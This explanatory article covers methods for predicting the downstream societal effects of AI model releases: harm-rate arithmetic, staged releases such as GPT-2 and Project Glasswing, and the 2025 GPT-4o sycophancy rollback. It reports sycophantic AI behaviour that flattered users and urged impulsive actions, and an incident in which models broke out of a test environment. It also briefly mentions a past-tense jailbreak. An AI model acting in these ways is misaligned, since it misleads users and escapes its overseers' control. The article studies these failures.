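# Measuring the societal effects of an AI model release before deployment

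## From a model's behaviour to its effects on society

Measuring the societal effects of an AI model release before deployment means estimating how a new or updated model will change the people and institutions that come into contact with it. These are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Their makers update them often, and each version behaves a little differently from the last. A new version may invent fewer sources, agree with its users more readily, or favour different phrases. Before a release, the company tests the candidate model (the version it is considering for release), and most of those tests measure the model's outputs. Downstream effects are the changes in people, institutions or the public record that follow from the model's use.

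Small differences in a model's behaviour matter when many people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If each of them held a single conversation a week, a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations would appear 70,000 times a week. Whether anyone can estimate the consequences in advance depends on finding a good proxy, something measurable before release that predicts the later effect. A proxy has predictive validity to the extent that its value before release matches the outcome after it.

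### From release to effect

A release changes the model's behaviour. People encounter the new behaviour in their conversations, and some of them act on it, such as by taking a suggested dose or pasting a suggested reference into a paper. The effects of these actions then add up across the population or spread to people who have never used the model. This chain can break at any point. For example, an invented reference does no damage if the user looks it up and deletes it.

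*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) is an early statement of this idea. It divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In its misinformation example, tests of the model alone can show how often it gets facts wrong. Studies of people using the system are needed to find out whether a wrong answer misleads anyone, because that depends on who is asking and in what setting. Whether many misled people then damage public knowledge depends on factors outside the product, such as fact-checkers and how people in a society share information.

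Google DeepMind (2023) surveyed existing safety evaluations and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Those figures are three years old, but more recent work on what developers publish gives little sign of a reversal. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models. It found that social-impact results were sparse, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. The review covered only properties of the model itself and excluded effects on trust, inequality and labour, because those depend on how people deploy the model.

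### Three kinds of effect

**Error propagation** is the movement of a false statement from a model's answer into documents, decisions and other people's work. It is unusually easy to see in scientific references, since a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references match no known work for other reasons, such as a garbled title, so they counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before language models spread. They estimated an excess of 146,932 references across four archives in 2025. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references in manuscripts sent to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In a set of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published version.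 *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one in 277 by early 2026.

A reader of one conversation would probably miss all this, because a fabricated reference looks like a real one and usually appears among real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contained only a few fabricated references. Their method detects an excess of unmatched references over a baseline, so it cannot identify which ones a model invented, and it cannot be applied to a single conversation, which has no baseline.

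**Shifts in reliance** are changes in how much people act on a model's advice, or turn to it instead of other people or their own judgment. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a programmer overrelies on a model by accepting generated code that contains a security hole. Overdependence is a pattern over time in which someone keeps using the model instead of learning and making judgments themselves. Neither overreliance nor overdependence necessarily shows in a transcript. A request for help with a difficult letter reads the same in the first month of use as in the twelfth, when the user may no longer be able to write one without help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts,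 describes overreliance as a risk that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing".

**Changes in content ecology** concern the mix of human and machine text, and how each influences the other. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. People read those pages, and developers train later models on them. A single conversation is even less informative here, because each text may be accurate and useful on its own while the collection as a whole becomes less varied. Ibrahim and colleagues point to experiments in which writers who had a model's help produced less varied ideas and drifted towards the same phrasing,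 even after the help stopped.

### The basic product

For the simplest harms there is a simple estimate:

$$\text{expected harms} = \text{users} \times \text{conversations per user} \times \text{behaviour rate} \times \text{chance of harm per occurrence}$$

The behaviour rate is the share of a model's responses or conversations that show a given behaviour, such as flattery or a fabricated source. In a hypothetical example, 100 million users hold 10 conversations each, for a total of one billion. If the behaviour rate is 0.01%, the behaviour occurs in 100,000 of those conversations. If each occurrence has a 5% chance of doing harm, the expected number of harms is 5,000.

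Now suppose the next version halves the behaviour rate to 0.005%, while use doubles to two billion conversations. The behaviour still occurs 100,000 times and is still expected to cause 5,000 injuries, even though the company can truthfully report that the model is twice as safe per conversation.

A behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.01% is hard to detect in an offline evaluation, which tests a model on a fixed set of prompts with no live users. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no example, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 30,000 prompts. A large enough set of prompts is only the first condition in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The prompts must also resemble those of real use, and good results must carry over to prompts outside the test.

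Estimating the last factor, the chance of harm, requires evidence about people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) provides some of this evidence. It calculates "overreliance risk" by multiplying the rate at which a model gives overconfident answers by the rate at which people rely on confidently worded ones. People relied on such answers about 65% of the time, and the overreliance risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study. This measure does not cover what happened to people who relied on wrong answers.

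### What the product leaves out

The formula treats its factors as fixed and unrelated to one another, but feedback can change them. Later authors can copy a fabricated reference from a published paper, and later models can learn from it, so one release can alter the error rate of another. Reliance can also reinforce itself. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a loop in which people who hand over their thinking to a system become worse at judging when to trust it, which would make harm more likely in the hundredth conversation than in the first.

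Multiplying users by conversations also leaves out interactions between people. Someone misled by a false reference in a journal may never have opened a chatbot, so the calculation does not count them. Many users can also be harmed by the same mistake. In the invented example, if each of the 100,000 bad answers independently has a 5% chance of doing harm, the total will be close to 5,000. If the answers all repeat one mistake, and there is a 5% chance that everyone acts on it and otherwise nobody does, the expected total is still 5,000, but the actual total is either 0 or 100,000. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a financial version, in which a market crash begins when several automated systems misread the same news and react in the same way.

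People also adapt to a model's behaviour, which can reduce or increase its effects. Users who have been misled once may start checking the model's answers, and journals may start screening reference lists. A behaviour can also attract use. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It became a public issue with OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. People may well return more often to a model that flatters them. In that case, a higher rate of sycophancy also increases the number of conversations, so the two factors cannot be estimated separately.

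For these reasons, the product is most reliable for harms that are quick and self-contained, such as a wrong dose. It covers only the first step of error propagation. It barely applies to content ecology, because any harm there is not tied to a particular occurrence.

### Putting real frequencies into the formula

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, show how much even one real number can change. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. A plain failure rate ignores how often people actually make each kind of harmful request. Their correction is:

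$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence in real use}$$

The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the sums come out like this:

| Category of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
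|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are four points apart, and the expected exposures differ almost tenfold. (The paper's main text has the results for these two categories the wrong way round. Its appendix has them right, as the multiplication confirms.)

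The method assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category, which nobody has shown. WildChat's users are also not a representative sample of chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A tenfold gap would remain even if both problems introduced considerable error. A more serious limit is that the method measures exposure rather than harm, so one fulfilled request for erotica counts the same as one fulfilled request for help with self-injury.

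Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright infringement by a model could cost a platform in legal liability. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright tests and multiply it by the share of adversarial queries (1%), the chance that an infringement ends in litigation (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. This gives an expected liability of around $10,000 a year for a platform with a thousand daily users. One factor is a stand-in, because no reliable figure exists for how many adversarial queries concern copyright. Assuming severe awards, or a million daily users, raises the total by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. They present the estimate as an illustration, and it varies too much with its assumptions to be of much use as a forecast.

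Their exercise on American teenagers shows the same effect of scale with newer models. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time, so they would have tied on a benchmark. But the estimated number of such interactions was 46,200 a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

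### What counts as a successful prediction

A forecast can be right in more than one sense. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out three standards for judging deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversation openings with a candidate model:

- **Taxonomy coverage:** did the list of problems drawn up before release include every important one that appeared afterwards?
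- **Directional accuracy:** did each known behaviour become more or less common, as predicted?
- **Rate calibration:** how close was the predicted rate to the rate in production traffic, the conversations real users have with the deployed model?

Suppose the old model fabricates sources in 0.010% of conversations and the new one will do so in 0.030%. A company that never thought to look for fabricated sources fails on coverage. A company that predicts a rise without giving a figure gets the direction right, and one that predicts 0.028% also gets the size about right. Williams and colleagues call calibration the most ambitious standard, since a well-calibrated forecast should get the direction right too. But when the change is small, a forecast can be close in size and still get the direction wrong. If the old rate is 0.010%, a forecast of 0.011% is close to an outcome of 0.009%, but it predicts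 a rise when the rate fell.

Knowing the direction of a change may be enough to choose between an old model and a new one, but calculating the harm product requires knowing its size. These standards cover only behaviour rates. To predict a downstream effect equally well, a company would also have to be right about how people respond.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They attribute the gap partly to benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, such as multiple-choice tests that a model can pass by using shortcuts. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores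 stayed about the same. In another, medical models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also can't anticipate everything. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Effects that build up across a whole society are difficult to measure even after release. Bengio and colleagues consider whether many small losses of personal autonomy could accumulate and weaken institutions. They call this possibility highly speculative and add that methods for detecting or measuring such aggregate effects are lacking. A company that forecast such an effect would have no agreed measurement to check its forecast against.

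## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A staged release gives access to a model in steps, from few users to many or from weaker versions to stronger ones. At each step, the company is meant to watch what people do with the model and hold back the next step if it sees trouble. This approach appeals to people trying to predict downstream effects because the evidence comes from actual use of the model.

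### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could write coherent paragraphs, which was striking at the time. Its release set the pattern for later ones. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the model's four sizes in stages, planning to use findings from the smaller ones to decide what to do with the larger ones. The version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the process.

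Some of those findings came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, and asked people whether the results were credible. About 66% of people rated stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the rating for real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the 774-million model's rating was closer to the largest model's than to the 355-million model's. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away. These studies came closer to measuring a downstream effect than most pre-release tests do, but they covered only what readers thought of a story, not what they did afterwards.

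OpenAI also measured how well software could tell GPT-2's text from human text, a task where guessing would be right half the time. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to its 40 most likely next words, those figures rose to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, built on a separate language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest version. Accuracy fell when GPT-2 was adapted to a particular kind of text, dropping to 76% in one test with Amazon reviews. Partners at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce ideologically consistent text.

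OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, mostly just after the February publicity, and a few explicit plans, but no working spam or phishing tools. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

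### What a quiet early stage can prove

In OpenAI's data, small models were a better guide to some properties of large models than to others. The credibility of the 774-million-parameter model's text was a fairly good guide to the credibility of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. But Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on a smaller model's text did worse on a larger model's, so a company that had tested its defences only at the first stage would have overestimated how well they would work at the last.

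The inference from "no misuse seen" is weaker still, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose *n* people use the early version, the company would notice a fraction *d* of any misusers, and it notices none. At 95% confidence, that rules out only misuse rates above roughly

$$\frac{3}{n \times d}$$

With 10,000 early users and perfect monitoring, up to 0.03% of them could still be misusers. In a release to 100 million people, that would be 30,000. If the company notices only one misuser in ten, the number rises to 300,000. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI did not publish a calculation of this kind.)

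Even this assumes that later users resemble the early ones. Running GPT-2 took some programming skill, which most of the people OpenAI saw discussing misuse lacked. So the tool's difficulty may explain why little misuse was seen in those months as much as people's intentions do. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse such models, and that it was hard to predict when one would arrive. Three years later, OpenAI's ChatGPT provided an easy interface to a much stronger model.

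OpenAI also could not observe everyone who had the model. Solaiman and colleagues describe state-backed groups as notoriously hard to monitor, and add that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was less immediate than they had thought, which is a much narrower claim than that the model was safe.

Some effects occur only when a large number of people use a model. A trial of any length with a few hundred careful researchers could have missed the excess of fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues found.

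*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board pick who gets early access, to widen the range of uses that come to light. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But a board can't prevent leaks or stop outsiders from building similar models. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Outside groups built their own versions of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the largest one.

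### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have models as capable. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the participants, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more organisations.

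Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, estimates how big a jump Mythos Preview was by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

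Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The first Mythos scan of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Glasswing introduced a new model and extra funding at the same time, so the rise in recorded flaws does not show how much each contributed.

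### Finding outpaced fixing

Glasswing's most useful finding was about the people who maintain software. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The May figures below come from a copy of the count posted on Openwall (2026), a security site, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

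| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled while the backlog tripled. Some of that backlog may not be real, because 3,225 of the reports in the November total went straight to maintainers, and Anthropic notes that these may include false positives. There was also a queue before reporting. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate flaws, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed as real. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process.

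VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew a harsher conclusion from the same project. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. It found 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the totals with September's and reports nearly 12,000 new findings in two months, but only 15 more fixes.

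The counts of 217 and 629 differ mostly because they define a fix differently. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers had since released a patch. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. Microsoft's security advisories rose from an average of about 100 a month before June to 1,415 in October, according to a count by the security firm Cisco Talos reported in Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). The difficulty of fixing flaws is clearest in open-source projects with few people to fix them.

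Handling the reports was itself a burden for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. According to KIberblick, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in October because of the volume arriving from all sources. Testing Mythos Preview alone could not have predicted this burden, because it depended on how many people were available to read the reports.

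### More flaws, and a steady share exploited

The surge in reported software flaws extended far beyond Glasswing. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI, but attributes only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic. Restricting one model did little to limit the overall rise because so many other people were searching with different tools.

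VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show a smaller rise in exploited flaws. Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Greig (2026) summarised for The Record, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts suspect that attackers are using AI to work out which flaws newly published patches fix. If so, a patch also helps attackers target people who have not yet installed it.

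The number of exploited flaws does not show whether early access prevented attacks, because Anthropic had no comparable group of software projects that went without the scans. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the danger was overstated. The number could also be low because defenders used their head start well.

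### What the stages are for now

OpenAI now uses stages mainly as safety checks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. At each stage, it aims to contain the model, test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and prevent misuse. The new safeguards followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses. That monitoring could in principle supply data on societal effects, but its stated purpose is to catch dangerous behaviour.

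OpenAI estimates a similarly narrow range of risks before deployment. Its governance framework lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. These are very large harms to society, but OpenAI largely approaches them by assessing what a model can do. For example, *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its Astra model because the model crossed a threshold for cybersecurity capability.

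Governments have begun to add their own stage to model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open about its testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers hacking challenges and simulated attacks on networks, which again test capability.

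None of these stages appears to be designed to measure societal effects. Glasswing came closest, because Anthropic published a count of patches, which are an outcome outside the model. Anthropic calls this count a slow but more reliable proxy for impact than the number of confirmed flaws. To turn such a stage into a measurement, a company would have to choose the outcome beforehand, record its level before anyone had access, and keep a comparable group without access, ideally by assigning access at random. It would also need enough time, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Thirty days may be long enough to find out whether a model can break into a network but too short to find out whether its users are slowly losing a skill.

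## A/B tests: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test provides a comparable group without the new model, which Project Glasswing lacked. The company randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the new version. Large internet companies rely heavily on these tests. Microsoft runs about 100,000 a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about predicting long-run effects from short experiments.

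OpenAI ran an A/B test before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company released it to everyone but began to withdraw it within four days because it was too sycophantic.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, describes four kinds of check and how the update did on them.

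| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch |
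| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

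Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The article doesn't give the size of that increase, and OpenAI's post-mortem mentions patterns of use as a metric but doesn't report a result for return visits. But the claim fits OpenAI's stated aims, since a spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

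The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged.

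### Four days in April

Test scores were good, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it anyway, citing positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,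 the company's first statement on the rollback.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions. If GG was the comparison in the April test, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG, and not the harm GG was already doing.

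### How thumbs-up ratings weakened the restraint

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies with high scores more likely. The signals reflect different aims, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI sets the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

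A simplified example shows how this could change the model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs signal, each reply's total is

$$\text{total} = (1-w) \times \text{main score} + w \times \text{thumbs score}$$

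The candid reply wins by 0.725 to 0.65 when *w* is 0.25, but the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65 when *w* is 0.5. The main signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin, but it has too little weight to decide the result. The two replies tie when *w* is 0.4, so two changes that each add 0.25 to *w* would look harmless when tested separately but would produce a model that flatters when combined.

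OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update combined several changes, including the new signal, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. It did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

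User approval had shaped GPT-4o before this update. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between two replies, a comparison ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Pre-release versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

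### Why the A/B test misled

The A/B test measured users' approval, which the model's sycophancy raised. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then used them again, along with other measures of what users liked, to evaluate it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether by being useful or by flattering people. A more sycophantic model gets a better result until the flattery starts to irritate users.

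Return visits have the same weakness, because counting them doesn't show whether people came back for help or for praise.

The A/B test may have measured users' approval accurately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who objected as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the company's post-mortem has no figures showing that average ratings fell after launch. But users rate a reply soon after receiving it, before they have acted on it, and month-long trials have since found that early ratings overstate lasting approval. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

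Of the four checks, the spot checks gave the best warning. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a programmer's commentary on the post-mortem, Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks. That seems fair for this launch, but one correct warning is weak evidence of predictive validity. To know how far to trust the testers, OpenAI would have to count how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

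### When the long-run effect reverses

Even with a better measure, a short test can miss effects that take months to appear. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Their experts mostly thought this was less of a problem than it might seem, because a change that helps in the short run usually helps in the long run too. A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

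Those results concern the same business measure, such as how much people use the service, at two dates, so they don't show that a rise in use means users are better off. The experts also named exceptions, and one of them, changes to the quality of what people see, is very close to sycophancy.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
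| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

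In each case, lower quality was associated with more activity at first and less later. A flattering chatbot could follow the same pattern, but nobody can tell from the GPT-4o episode because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. People may also never tire of flattery, in which case a longer test of return visits would be just as misleading. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

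### Separating learned behaviour from immediate response

Google's search advertising team developed a way to measure how a product changes its users. Showing more adverts has an immediate effect, since people have more to click on. Over time, people who see many poor adverts also learn to ignore them, which the team calls ads blindness. Running the test for longer mixes the two effects. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that the immediate effect shifts with the seasons and with other updates, and that even small shifts can hide the effect of learning.

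Their first solution was to give both groups the same product for a period after the test. Suppose one group has seen extra adverts for three months and the other has not, and Google then shows both the normal number. If the first group still clicks less often, the difference must come from what its members learned, because nothing else differs between the groups.

This produces no result until the test is over, so the team added a second comparison that runs during it. Each day, Google shows the extra adverts to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the standard number. The fresh sample and the long-term group then see the same number of adverts, but only the long-term group has had time to adapt, so the difference between them measures learning as it happens.

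The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Good adverts made people more willing to click, and poor ones made them less willing. Google used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, although it had few data points because each study took about three months. The predictions worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advert system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. On smartphones, the learned effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

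A chatbot company could copy this design. After a two-month test of a new version, it could give everyone the same model and see whether the people who had used the more flattering one now checked fewer answers or asked for reassurance more often. OpenAI's post-mortem describes no such comparison. The method would reveal changes in how people use the chatbot but miss effects that appear only elsewhere in their lives, such as a bad investment or a lost friendship.

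### Predicting the long run from the short run

If waiting is impossible, a company can try to forecast. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a widely used method. It needs two sets of data. In the first, from the past, researchers know people's short-run measures *S* and their long-run outcome *Y*, and they work out how to predict *Y* from *S*. The second is the new experiment, which has run only long enough to give *S*. The predicted value of *Y* is the surrogate index, and the forecast effect is the difference in its average between the two groups:

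$$\text{forecast effect} = \text{average predicted } Y_{\text{new version}} - \text{average predicted } Y_{\text{old version}}$$

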